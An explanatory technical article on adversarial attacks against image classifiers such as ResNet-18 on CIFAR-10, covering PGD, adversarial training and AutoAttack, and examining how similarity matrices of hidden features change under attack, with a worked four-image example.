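# How neural networks represent adversarial images, and what similarity matrices show about why perturbations succeed

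## Adversarial examples and hidden-layer features

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly and deliberately so that a classifier mislabels it. The alteration is called the perturbation, and the original is called the clean image. People usually can't tell the adversarial image from the clean one. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), where they made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label varied photographs "ostrich" by changing pixel values too slightly for the eye to notice.

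A neural network turns pixels into a label through a series of layers, and researchers can record each layer's output. They can therefore run a clean image and its adversarial version through the same network and compare the two layer by layer.

Most such experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, including cats, dogs, ships and trucks. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. The small size reduces computation, which matters because an attack on a single image can take dozens of passes through the network.

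### The perturbation budget

"Small" needs a definition, and the perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$ (epsilon), supplies one. The most common rule limits the change to each colour value separately. If $x$ is the clean image and $x'$ the altered one, then

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

where the left-hand side is the largest change to any single value. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Image files store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, so no value may move by more than eight steps, about 3% of the range. Some studies instead limit the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation (the $\ell_2$ norm).

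The perturbation budget is an imperfect proxy for human perception. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) tested people on the perturbed images that a highly robust network got wrong, and people got many of them wrong too. Some perturbations within the budget evidently change what an image appears to show, at least when the attacked network is highly robust.

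### How an attack finds the perturbation

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It relies on the loss $L$, a number that is high when the network gives a low probability to the correct label $y$. Training lowers the loss by changing the network's weights. PGD leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by changing the pixels. One step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} L(f(x^{t}), y)\big)\Big).$$

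Here $f$ is the network and $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the rate at which the loss rises as each of the 3,072 colour values increases. PGD uses only the sign of each rate, adding the step size $\alpha$ to a value if increasing it raises the loss and subtracting $\alpha$ if decreasing it does. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ then moves any value that differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$ back to that limit.

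In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use typical CIFAR-10 settings, with a budget of 8/255 and ten steps of 2/255. A colour value that starts at 100 and whose gradient stays positive rises to 102, 104, 106 and 108, then stops because the projection undoes any further increase. The remaining steps matter for values whose gradient changes sign.

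The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of full size $\epsilon$. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made the many-step version, PGD, standard in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, usually with a random starting point inside the budget. For a handful of images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starts each. The final losses were nearly equal, which suggested that PGD finds perturbations about as damaging as any gradient-based method could. But the perturbations lay far apart, at angles close to 90 degrees. One clean image therefore has many adversarial versions, and hidden-layer measurements apply to the particular version the attack found.

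The formula above describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong label. A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong label $y_t$. It computes the loss for $y_t$ and subtracts the gradient step instead of adding it, to raise the probability of that class. The choice of attack affects what a study of hidden features can find, because an untargeted attack may push far more images toward some wrong labels than others. Su and colleagues therefore added targeted attacks with the targets spread evenly, so that every class receives the same number of perturbed images.

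### From pixels to class scores

ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers of weights, is a common choice for these comparisons. Its first layer slides small filters across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Later layers apply filters to the maps of earlier ones, so they detect larger and more complex patterns. The version that researchers usually run on CIFAR-10 begins with 64 maps of 32 by 32 numbers and ends with 512 maps of 4 by 4.

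Global average pooling then replaces each of the 512 maps by its mean. The result is a vector $h$ of 512 numbers, the output of the penultimate layer. Pooling discards position: a pattern in the top left corner and the same pattern in the bottom right contribute equally. The final layer is linear and computes a score for each class $c$,

$$z_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c,$$

where $w_c$ is a list of 512 weights for that class and $b_c$ a constant. The class with the highest score becomes the label.

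An image's latent features, or representation, at any hidden layer are that layer's activation values for the image, treated as a vector. Su and colleagues, like many other researchers, use "representation" without qualification to mean the one at the penultimate layer. The activations of an earlier convolutional layer can be either flattened into a vector or pooled first. For the last feature maps of ResNet-18, flattening gives 8,192 numbers and pooling gives 512, and the two vectors may give different measures of how far an image's representation has moved.

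### Why a faint change can move the features far

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect as many small changes adding up. Suppose a unit multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and adds the results. An attacker who knows the weights can shift every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. If the weights have average magnitude $m$, the unit's output grows by $\epsilon m n$. The total effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$.

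For a CIFAR-10 image with a budget of 8/255, the product is about $96m$. A random pattern of pluses and minuses of the same size also looks like faint noise, but its effects mostly cancel. If the weights are all of similar magnitude, it typically moves the output by only about $1.7m$, some 55 times less.

No single first-layer unit in ResNet-18 receives input from the whole image, so the sum applies to the network as a whole, and only to the extent that the network is nearly linear within the perturbation budget. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it is, because designers choose nearly linear components that are easy to train. In practice, random noise does much less harm than adversarial perturbations. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until they were hardly readable, and a network still labelled 51% correctly. Adversarial perturbations about a sixteenth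 as strong reduced accuracy to zero.

Depth can add to the effect, because each layer may stretch the difference it receives from the one before. Szegedy and colleagues calculated the maximum factor by which each layer of AlexNet could stretch a difference, and got values between 2.75 and 11. Multiplying these factors across the eight layers, ignoring normalisation steps, gives a maximum stretch of nearly 800,000 times. The actual stretch may be far smaller. Factors this large allow adversarial examples but don't guarantee them, whereas small factors would have ruled them out.

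An adversarial example and its clean original look alike, but a network's features can still place them in different classes. This undermines the practice, already common when Goodfellow and colleagues wrote their paper, of using the distance between two images' features to measure how alike the images look.

### Training networks to resist

A standardly trained network learns from clean images only. Adversarial training replaces these with adversarial examples made afresh throughout training. Mądry and colleagues state the aim as a min-max problem:

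$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which seeks the perturbation $\delta$ within the budget that raises the loss most. Training seeks the weights $\theta$ that minimize the average loss under this attack, which is the outer minimum. In practice, for each batch of images, the training program runs PGD against the current weights and then updates the weights on the perturbed images.

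In *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) compare standard and adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They trained a wide ResNet each way and attacked it with PGD at 8/255.

| Share of images labelled correctly | Clean, training set | Clean, test set | Attacked, training set | Attacked, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
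| Standardly trained | 100.0% | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained | 100.0% | 87.6% | 98.2% | 44.2% |

In the table, the robust network withstands almost every attack on its training images but fails on more than half of the attacked test images. Most of the training "adversarial examples" are therefore classified correctly, though studies of robust networks still use the term for these failed attacks. Features from training and test images thus come from quite different situations, which matters for any later comparison.

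TRADES is a widely used alternative, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived by splitting a classifier's error under attack into two parts. One part is the error on clean images. The other comes from images that the classifier labels correctly but that lie so close to the boundary between classes that a permitted perturbation can carry them across. For many classes, Su and colleagues write the training loss as

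$$L_{CE}\big(f(x), y\big) + \beta \cdot L_{KL}\big(f(x), f(\bar{x})\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the network's predicted probabilities for the perturbed image $\bar{x}$ differ from those for the clean one. PGD finds $\bar{x}$ by maximising that divergence. The constant $\beta$, often 6, sets how much clean accuracy to trade for stability. Mądry's method updates the weights on perturbed images alone, while TRADES uses both versions of each image. This difference could well affect the hidden features.

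### Measuring robustness with AutoAttack

A network may withstand PGD only because the attack was weak. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found two weaknesses in the standard version. With a fixed step size, PGD often fails to reach the best perturbation. And when a network assigns almost all the probability to the correct class, the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. In one defended network, the gradient was zero for nearly every pixel. Dividing all the class scores by a constant, which changes no label, was enough to make the attack work again.

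Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune:

- an untargeted PGD that adjusts its own step size;
- a targeted version of it, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn, with a loss that rescaling the scores cannot weaken;
- a targeted attack called FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses a class boundary;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and works by trial and error on the network's outputs.

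An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran the four attacks on more than 50 published models. In all but two cases they got lower accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models it was more than ten points lower. Attack strength matters just as much when comparing hidden features, because a weak attack leaves many images correctly classified, and their features may have moved very little.

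RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its most commonly reported test is CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, according to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021). *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a mean accuracy under attack of 53.44% for the 98 networks listed for that test. The most robust network scored 75.28% under attack and 93.6% on clean images.

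### The open question

An attack sets out to change the output, and the output depends only on $h$. Some change in the hidden features is therefore certain whenever the attack succeeds, and finding one is no discovery. The final layer's formula even gives the least that must happen. To lift the score of a wrong class $k$ above that of the original class $c$, the change $\Delta h$ in the penultimate vector must satisfy

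$$(w_k - w_c)\cdot \Delta h \;>\; z_c - z_k,$$

where the right-hand side is the lead that class $c$ had on the clean image. This constrains $\Delta h$ along one direction out of 512. The perturbed vector could land among the features of genuine class-$k$ images, or just across the boundary in a region where no natural image falls, and the label would be the same.

The way a perturbation changes an image's features can be measured. One published observation is that clean images, sorted by true class, form tighter groups than their perturbed versions do. How early in the network the two versions diverge can also be measured, but not with the formula, which applies to the penultimate layer. It is harder to settle whether such findings explain why the attack works, since scattered features could be a cause of the wrong label or another result of the same perturbation. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues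 (2026) argue in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that earlier theories gave no representation-level mechanism for why particular perturbations succeed. Their own proposal is one of several competing explanations.

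## How to build and read a similarity matrix

A similarity matrix is a square table that compares the hidden features of each pair of images in a batch. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ measures how alike the features of images $i$ and $j$ are. To study an attack, researchers build one matrix from the clean images and another from the perturbed versions, and compare the two.

Tung and Mori (2019), in *Similarity-Preserving Knowledge Distillation*, drew such matrices for batches of 128 clean CIFAR-10 test images, as part of their work on training a small network to imitate a large one. Images of the same class had similar features, and grouping the images by class made this visible as bright blocks along the diagonal. Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Feature Relation Consistency for Adversarial Robustness*, used such matrices to compare clean and adversarial images. They call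 a matrix compact when its diagonal blocks are bright and distinct. In a diffuse matrix, the blocks are faint or merge with their surroundings.

### The procedure

The steps below follow Liu and colleagues, except that they add a class-balanced batch.

1. Choose a trained network, an attack and a hidden layer.
2. Draw a batch with the same number of images from each class, for instance 25 from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.
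3. Attack every image, and keep the clean and perturbed copies in the same order.
4. Run both copies through the network with its weights fixed, and record the activations at the chosen layer.
5. Average each feature map over its positions, which leaves one vector per image.
6. Divide each vector by its length.
7. Multiply the matrix of vectors by its transpose, once for the clean batch and once for the perturbed one.
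8. Sort the rows and columns by class and plot the result, with high values bright.

CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, but a batch drawn from it usually doesn't, which is why Tung and Mori's blocks differ in size. Liu and colleagues plotted the first 256 test images, which can't be divided equally among ten classes. When class sizes differ, larger classes count for more in any average over the matrix.

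Sorting the images changes how the matrix looks but not the values in it. Liu and colleagues sort by true class, which is known for every image and stays the same under attack. One can also sort by the label the network assigns, and a later example shows how much this choice can matter.

### From activations to cosines

Suppose the chosen layer produces $C$ feature maps of $H$ by $W$ numbers. For image $i$ and map $c$, pooling gives

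$$a_{i,c} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{w=1}^{W} F_{i,c,h,w},$$

where $F$ holds the activations. Dividing the vector $a_i$ by its length gives a unit vector, and stacking the unit vectors of all $B$ images as rows gives a matrix $Q$ with $B$ rows and $C$ columns:

$$q_i = \frac{a_i}{\|a_i\|_2}, \qquad M = QQ^{\top}, \qquad M_{ij} = q_i \cdot q_j = \cos\theta_{ij}.$$

Here $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the feature vectors of images $i$ and $j$. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The matrix $M$ is symmetric, and its diagonal entries are always 1 because the angle between a vector and itself is zero.

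Cosine similarity does not depend on the length of the activation vector $h$. If the attack doubles every activation of an image, the image's row in the matrix stays the same. The label also stays the same if the final layer has no constants $b_c$, because doubling $h$ then doubles every class score. If the layer has constants, a change in length alone can change the label.

Tung and Mori flattened the feature maps instead of pooling them, took dot products of the unscaled vectors, and then divided each row of the resulting matrix by its Euclidean length. Unlike cosines, the entries depend on how many images of each class the batch contains. If an image is equally similar to all $k$ images of its class, including itself, and has zero similarity to the rest, each of those $k$ entries is $1/\sqrt{k}$. The entries are 0.33 for a class with nine images and 0.25 for a class with sixteen, even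 though both classes are equally tight. Brightness in their plots therefore can't be compared with brightness in a plot of cosine similarities.

### The within-between gap and the matrix difference

Judging compactness by eye is unreliable, partly because it depends on the colour scale. The within-between gap is a simple numerical measure:

$$G = \underset{\substack{i<j\\ y_i=y_j}}{\mathrm{mean}}\, M_{ij} \;-\; \underset{\substack{i<j\\ y_i\neq y_j}}{\mathrm{mean}}\, M_{ij}.$$

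The first mean covers pairs from the same class, and the second covers pairs from different classes. A gap near 1 means images are nearly parallel within classes and nearly at right angles across them. A gap of zero means class makes no difference on average, and a negative gap means images resemble other classes more than their own. The condition $i<j$ leaves out the diagonal, whose ones would inflate the first mean.

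Liu and colleagues use a different number, the matrix difference or DS, which compares the clean matrix $M$ with the perturbed matrix $M'$ entry by entry:

$$DS = \frac{1}{B^2}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\big|M'_{ij}-M_{ij}\big|.$$

They computed this measure to test whether accuracy falls more on batches whose similarity matrices change more. It is one of the measures that *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes as norms of the difference between two similarity matrices.

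DS has no sign, so it rises whether the attack pulls a class apart, pushes two classes together, or makes the perturbed matrix more compact than the clean one. DS also mostly reflects pairs from different classes. In a batch with 25 images from each of ten classes, 56,250 of the 62,500 entries compare images of different classes, 6,000 compare different images of the same class, and 250 lie on the diagonal. If an attack lowered every within-class cosine by 0.5 and changed nothing else, the gap would fall by 0.5 but DS would be only 0.048. The same change in every between-class cosine would give a DS of 0.45. It therefore makes sense to report both DS and the gap, along with the two means that make up the gap.

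### What each choice changes

An attack on a standardly trained network usually succeeds on every image, so the perturbed matrix describes only misclassified images. With an adversarially trained network, the matrix describes a mixture of correctly classified and misclassified images. At the test accuracies that Cianfarani and colleagues measured for their robust network, and assuming the attack rarely corrects a mistake, a batch of 250 would contain about 31 images that were wrong from the start, about 109 that changed from right to wrong, and about 110 that stayed right. The gap for such a batch averages over all three groups. Liu and colleagues' published matrices also mix these groups, because they come from adversarially trained networks and test images.

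A network's capacity affects its similarity matrix even without an attack. Tung and Mori found more distinct blocks in a network with 2.2 million parameters than in one with 0.2 million. The baseline for a perturbed matrix should therefore be the clean matrix from the same network, because a fixed standard of compactness would rate small networks poorly even on clean images.

**Training or test images.** A network trained for long enough fits its training images almost perfectly, and their features can form much tighter groups than those of new images. Su and colleagues confirmed that the extreme clustering on training images does not carry over to test images, and found that the gap is larger after adversarial or TRADES training. Attacks also succeed at different rates on training and test images. For the robust network of Cianfarani and colleagues, a perturbed batch of 250 training images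 would contain only four or five errors, so a compact matrix from that batch would show little about how the network fails.

**The attack.** An untargeted attack spreads wrong labels unevenly across classes. If the images are sorted by assigned label, this changes the sizes of the blocks, and some classes may be missing altogether. Sorting by true class leaves the block sizes unaffected. Su and colleagues used class-balanced targeted attacks: they perturbed images of class 0 toward class 1, those of class 1 toward class 2, and so on, with the last class perturbed toward class 0.

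**All images or only successful attacks.** Keeping only images that the network labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it removes the mixture described above, but it biases the sample towards images that were easiest to push across a boundary. If some classes are easier to attack than others, it also upsets the class balance. The clean matrix has to use the same images, otherwise the comparison confounds the effect of the attack with a difference between easy and hard images. A careful study would report results for both the full batch and the selected images.

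**The layer.** Liu and colleagues apply their method to the last residual block by default. In ResNet-18, pooling that block's output gives the penultimate vector $h$. Tung and Mori suggest that earlier layers are less informative because they respond to patterns found in many kinds of image. An early-layer matrix may therefore be faint even without an attack, so checking whether the attack made it fainter requires the clean matrix from the same layer. Flattening the output instead of pooling it can also make a matrix fainter, because flattening keeps spatial position.

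Any change to the pixels moves the features somewhat, so a difference between the clean and perturbed matrices could come from the size of the change alone. To test this, researchers add random noise of equal size to the clean images and build a third matrix. Su and colleagues drew the noise for each colour value from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8/255, and it barely disturbed the clusters of a standardly trained network. This noise has about the same Euclidean length as a perturbation that moves every value by the full 8/255, but it exceeds the budget because about a third of the values move by more than 8/255. Adding or subtracting exactly 8/255 at random for each value would match both the length and the maximum change.

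### A constructed example with four images

This invented example is small enough to check by hand. It has two classes, A and B, with two images each, and every image has two features. Each image's feature vector has length 1, so a single angle describes it. The final layer uses the first feature as the score for A and the second as the score for B, so it assigns label A to angles below 45 degrees and label B to angles above.

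The clean images A1, A2, B1 and B2 lie at 0, 10, 80 and 90 degrees. The classifier gets all four right. In that order, the similarity matrix is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.985 & 0.174 & 0 \\ 0.985 & 1 & 0.342 & 0.174 \\ 0.174 & 0.342 & 1 & 0.985 \\ 0 & 0.174 & 0.985 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The vectors in each of the two within-class pairs are 10 degrees apart, so the mean within-class cosine is 0.985. The four between-class pairs have cosines of 0.174, 0, 0.342 and 0.174, with a mean of 0.172. The gap is 0.985 − 0.172, or 0.81, and the matrix is compact.

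**All four images cross the boundary.** Suppose an attack reflects every vector in the 45-degree line. A1 moves to 90 degrees, A2 to 80, B1 to 10 and B2 to 0. The classifier now labels both A images B and both B images A, so accuracy falls from 100% to 0%. But the angle between every pair is unchanged. For example, A1 and A2 are still 10 degrees apart, and A1 and B1 are still 80 degrees apart. The perturbed matrix is therefore identical to the clean one, so DS is 0 and the gap is still 0.81.

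**Two images cross.** Suppose instead that A1 and B2 stay where they are, while A2 moves to 85 degrees and B1 to 5. Accuracy is 50%, and the matrix becomes

$$M' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.087 & 0.996 & 0 \\ 0.087 & 1 & 0.174 & 0.996 \\ 0.996 & 0.174 & 1 & 0.087 \\ 0 & 0.996 & 0.087 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The bright entries are no longer in the diagonal blocks. The within-class mean is 0.087 and the between-class mean is 0.541, a gap of −0.45. The six pairs change by 0.898, 0.823, 0, 0.168, 0.823 and 0.898. Each pair appears twice in the 4 × 4 matrix, so the changes total 7.22. Dividing by the 16 entries gives a DS of 0.45.

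The perturbed features are grouped more tightly than the clean ones were, but by assigned label, so sorting by true class hides the structure. The network now assigns label A to A1 and B1, and label B to A2 and B2. Sorting by assigned label puts the images in the order A1, B1, A2, B2. The within-group mean is then 0.996 and the between-group mean is 0.087, a gap of 0.91.

This case also shows why the gap has to exclude the diagonal. Including the diagonal's four ones would raise the within-class mean from 0.087 to 0.544 and change the gap by true class from −0.45 to 0.00. The effect is much weaker in large batches.

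**No image crosses.** Finally, suppose the attack moves A1 to 20 degrees, A2 to 40, B1 to 50 and B2 to 70. Every image stays on its own side, so accuracy is still 100%. The within-class mean is 0.940, but the between-class mean rises to 0.840, which leaves a gap of only 0.10. A2 and B1 receive different labels, yet they are as similar as the two clean A images were.

| Case | Accuracy | Gap by true class | Gap by assigned label | DS |
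|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100% | 0.81 | 0.81 | – |
| All four cross | 0% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Two cross | 50% | −0.45 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| None cross | 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The compactness of a matrix therefore doesn't determine whether the network's answers are right. DS also doesn't have to follow the loss of accuracy. In the table, DS is 0 when accuracy falls by 100 points and 0.35 when accuracy doesn't fall at all. The definitions don't require the two numbers to correlate, so any correlation in real networks would be due to those networks and attacks.

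The diffuse matrix in the last case reflects a loss of separation between the classes. A2 and B1 are each 5 degrees from the boundary, whereas the nearest clean images were 35 degrees away. Both are still classified correctly, but a slightly stronger attack could turn them into errors.

### Why rotations and reflections leave the matrix unchanged

The mirrored case is an instance of a general rule. A rotation or reflection of the feature space corresponds to multiplying $Q$ by an orthogonal matrix $R$, which by definition satisfies $RR^{\top}=I$. The similarity matrix of the transformed features is

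$$(QR)(QR)^{\top} = QRR^{\top}Q^{\top} = QQ^{\top} = M.$$

In the example, $R$ swaps the two features. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) notes that the converse also holds, so two feature matrices of the same shape have the same product matrix only if one is a rotation or reflection of the other. The similarity matrix therefore fully determines how the unit vectors are arranged relative to one another, but not the orientation of the arrangement.

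The classifier's output depends on exactly that. If the rows of $W$ are the weight vectors of the classes, the scores without constants are $QW^{\top}$ before the transformation and $QRW^{\top}$ after it. These generally differ. The original scores would return if someone also replaced $W$ by $WR$, because

$$(QR)(WR)^{\top} = QRR^{\top}W^{\top} = QW^{\top}.$$

Karasan deliberately makes this kind of compensating change in language models to obtain networks with different hidden coordinates but the same output. An attacker who changes only pixels does not change the weights, so nothing compensates for the rotation.

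Ignoring rotation is often an advantage when comparing separately trained networks, because they may store the same information along different axes. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) recommends the product matrix because it is free of "the arbitrary coordinate frame". Tung and Mori likewise wanted their small network to reproduce the large network's similarities between images without copying its axes. But a clean image and its perturbed version pass through the same network and the same final layer. The axes are therefore not arbitrary, and a method designed for comparing different networks discards information that decides the label. Klabunde and colleagues warn more generally that a measure can give a high similarity score to networks that behave differently if it ignores a transformation that matters.

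Real attacks work on each image separately, and nothing makes them produce an exact reflection of a whole batch, but they could come close. Suppose the features of each of ten classes have shrunk to a single point, with equal angles between all the points. Permuting the points then leaves the matrix unchanged. In 1,334,961 of these permutations, no class keeps its own place, and each of them gives 0% accuracy with a DS of zero. The circular targeted attack aims at one of them. If it moved every image all the way to its target cluster, the matrix sorted by true class would look unchanged.

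A joint matrix of clean and perturbed images avoids the problem. Karasan stacks two sets of features before multiplying, and the same construction works for the clean features $Q$ and the perturbed features $Q'$:

$$\begin{pmatrix} Q \\ Q' \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} Q \\ Q' \end{pmatrix}^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} QQ^{\top} & QQ'^{\top} \\ Q'Q^{\top} & Q'Q'^{\top} \end{pmatrix}.$$

The top left and bottom right blocks are the two ordinary similarity matrices. The block $Q'Q^{\top}$ compares each perturbed image with each clean one, and its diagonal compares each perturbed image with its own original. In the mirrored case, the mean of that diagonal is 0.17, but it would be 1 if the attack had not changed the features. The perturbed A images have a mean cosine of 0.17 with the clean A images and 0.99 with the clean B images, which shows the exchange. Rotating the clean and perturbed features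 together would leave the joint matrix unchanged, but no attack can do this because the clean features stay fixed.

### Shared activation and centring

The angles in the example all lie between 0 and 90 degrees, as they do in many real networks. Most convolutional networks apply a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, after each layer or block, so the activations and their averages are never negative. The cosine of two such vectors has the same sign as the sum $\sum_c a_{i,c}\,a_{j,c}$, so it cannot be negative either. It is 0 only when the two images have no active feature in common.

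Unrelated images usually share some active features, so the background of the matrix is rarely black. If the values entering the ReLU are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution for every image and feature, then with many features the cosine between two images is close to $1/\pi$, or 0.32. If pooling first averages 16 independent positions, as many as there are in the last feature maps of ResNet-18, the cosine rises to 0.88, because averaging shrinks the differences between features but keeps their shared positive mean. Trained features are not random, so the numbers for a real network will differ, but a cosine of 0.8 between two images is not by itself evidence that the network treats them as similar.

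Centring removes the shared part. It subtracts the batch's mean vector from every image's vector, after pooling and before scaling to length 1:

$$\tilde{a}_i = a_i - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} a_j.$$

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) centres features before computing similarities unless it states otherwise, but Liu and colleagues' formulas include no centring.

Centred vectors add up to zero, so some of the cosines between them must be negative. For $K$ balanced classes at equal and maximal angles, Su and colleagues give the cosine between two centred class means as $-1/(K-1)$, which is −0.11 for ten classes. If every image sat on its class mean, the within-between gap would be 1.11 for ten classes and 2 for two classes. Gaps from centred and uncentred matrices are therefore on different scales.

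Centring can change more than the scale of the similarities. It raises the gap from 0.81 to 1.98 for the clean images in the four-image example, and from 0.10 to 1.69 in the case where no image crosses. In that case, the attack had moved all the vectors toward the 45-degree line, which gave them a large common component. Centring removes that component, so the two classes point in nearly opposite directions and a matrix that looked diffuse now looks compact. A claim that an attack makes the matrix diffuse is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the features were centred.

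The choice of which mean to subtract also matters. Klabunde and colleagues note that centring preserves the distances between vectors but changes the angles, and that it treats two sets of features as equivalent if they differ only by a constant shift. But such a shift can change a classifier's labels. Adding 1.5 to the second feature of all four clean images would make the network label them all B and cut accuracy to 50%. Centring each batch on its own mean removes this shift and makes DS zero. Subtracting the clean mean from both batches preserves it, and Su and colleagues did this when they compared the class means of perturbed images with those of clean ones.

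## Measuring how tightly classes cluster under attack

Liu and colleagues found that clean images form tighter groups than their perturbed versions, and used this to motivate a new way of training robust networks. They compared plots of the similarity matrices for clean and perturbed images, checked whether batches whose matrices change more also lose more accuracy, and then trained networks to keep the two matrices alike. The training experiments give the most direct evidence about cause, because the researchers deliberately changed the features and measured how accuracy changed.

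### The plots

Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with four robust training methods: Mądry's adversarial training; TRADES; adversarial logit pairing (ALP), which penalises differences between the class scores of an image's clean and perturbed versions; and MART, which puts extra emphasis on images the network gets wrong. For each network, they plotted the clean and perturbed similarity matrices of the first 256 test images, sorted by true class. The blocks on the diagonal were more distinct in the clean matrix for all four networks. Further batches from the network with Mądry's training showed the same pattern.

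All these networks were trained robustly, so the plots don't show what happens in a network with standard training. Liu and colleagues also judged compactness by eye, without reporting a within-between gap or any other measure of it for each matrix.

Sorting images by true class creates another difficulty, because misclassified images make the diagonal blocks fainter. A perturbed cat image whose features resemble those of dogs dims the cat block, even if it clusters tightly with the dogs. On the whole test set, the network trained with Mądry's method correctly labelled 83.3% of clean images and 50.0% of images perturbed by a 20-step PGD attack. If errors are independent, both images are correctly labelled in about 69% of same-class pairs before the attack and 25% after it. That drop alone should make the blocks fainter, whether the misclassified images scatter or cluster elsewhere.

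### The merged block of animal classes

Liu and colleagues noticed that CIFAR-10's six animal classes (bird, cat, deer, dog, frog and horse, numbered 2 to 7) ran together into one large block in the middle of the matrix, while the four vehicle classes (airplane, automobile, ship and truck, numbered 0, 1, 8 and 9) had brighter blocks of their own. They concluded that networks easily confuse the animal classes, and suggested giving those images more weight in training.

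Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*, had already found the same grouping with a different method. They took a trained network, removed its ReLU and normalisation layers, and replaced maximum pooling with average pooling. This left a single linear map from pixels to class scores, with one weight vector per class. In an adversarially trained network, the cosines between these vectors were close to 1 within the animals and within the non-animals, and close to −1 across the two groups. The pattern was much weaker in networks with standard training. They also measured distances between the classes' mean features in the original, nonlinear network, and found the animals close together there too.

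The weight vectors don't depend on any attacked image, so the merged block probably comes from robust training rather than the attack, and it should also appear in the clean matrix. The ten classes form 45 pairs, 15 of which are pairs of animals, so in a balanced batch a third of the between-class entries compare one kind of animal with another. High similarity in those entries lowers the within-between gap even when the network labels every image correctly. Computing the gap separately for animals, for non-animals and across the two groups would show whether an attack makes classes within a group harder to separate or makes the two groups themselves harder to separate.

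### Matrix change and lost accuracy

To relate the matrices to errors, Liu and colleagues computed DS, the mean absolute difference between the two matrices, for each batch of CIFAR-10 images and counted the correct predictions lost under attack. The Pearson correlation between DS and this count was 0.491 for Mądry's adversarial training, 0.366 for TRADES and 0.428 for ALP, which they call moderately strong. They also plotted MART but don't give its coefficient in the text. Squaring the three coefficients shows that a linear fit on DS accounts for 24%, 13% and 18% of the variation in lost accuracy, respectively.

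A positive correlation would arise even if the arrangement of the classes played no part in the errors. Suppose an attack moves a share $p$ of the images into a wrong class and leaves the others exactly where they were. Suppose also that a cosine changes by $d$ on average whenever at least one of its two images has moved. Then, leaving aside the diagonal,

$$DS = d\,\big(1-(1-p)^2\big).$$

A batch that loses 30% of its labels has a DS of $0.51d$, and one that loses 40% has a DS of $0.64d$. DS rises with the share of labels lost because both measure how many images moved.

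The same budget also affects some images more than others. When a perturbation shifts the features further, the matrix changes more and a larger number of images cross a boundary. The mix of classes could matter too, since a batch with many cats and birds is likely to have more misclassified images than one with many ships. DS would also be high for a batch whose matrix became more compact under attack. The correlation is therefore consistent with diffuse features causing errors, but it would look much the same if a large shift in the features caused both the errors and the diffuse matrix. A fairer test would compare batches with the same mix of classes and the same average shift per image, and use the gap instead of DS.

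### Training the two matrices to match

Liu and colleagues call their training method Latent Feature Relation Consistency. It adds a penalty to an existing robust training loss. For a batch of $B$ images with clean matrix $M$ and perturbed matrix $M'$, the penalty is

$$L_{\mathrm{rel}} = \frac{1}{B^2}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{|M'_{ij}-M_{ij}|},$$

and with Mądry's adversarial training the total loss becomes

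$$L_{CE}\big(f(X'),Y\big) + \lambda L_{\mathrm{rel}}, \qquad \lambda = 100.$$

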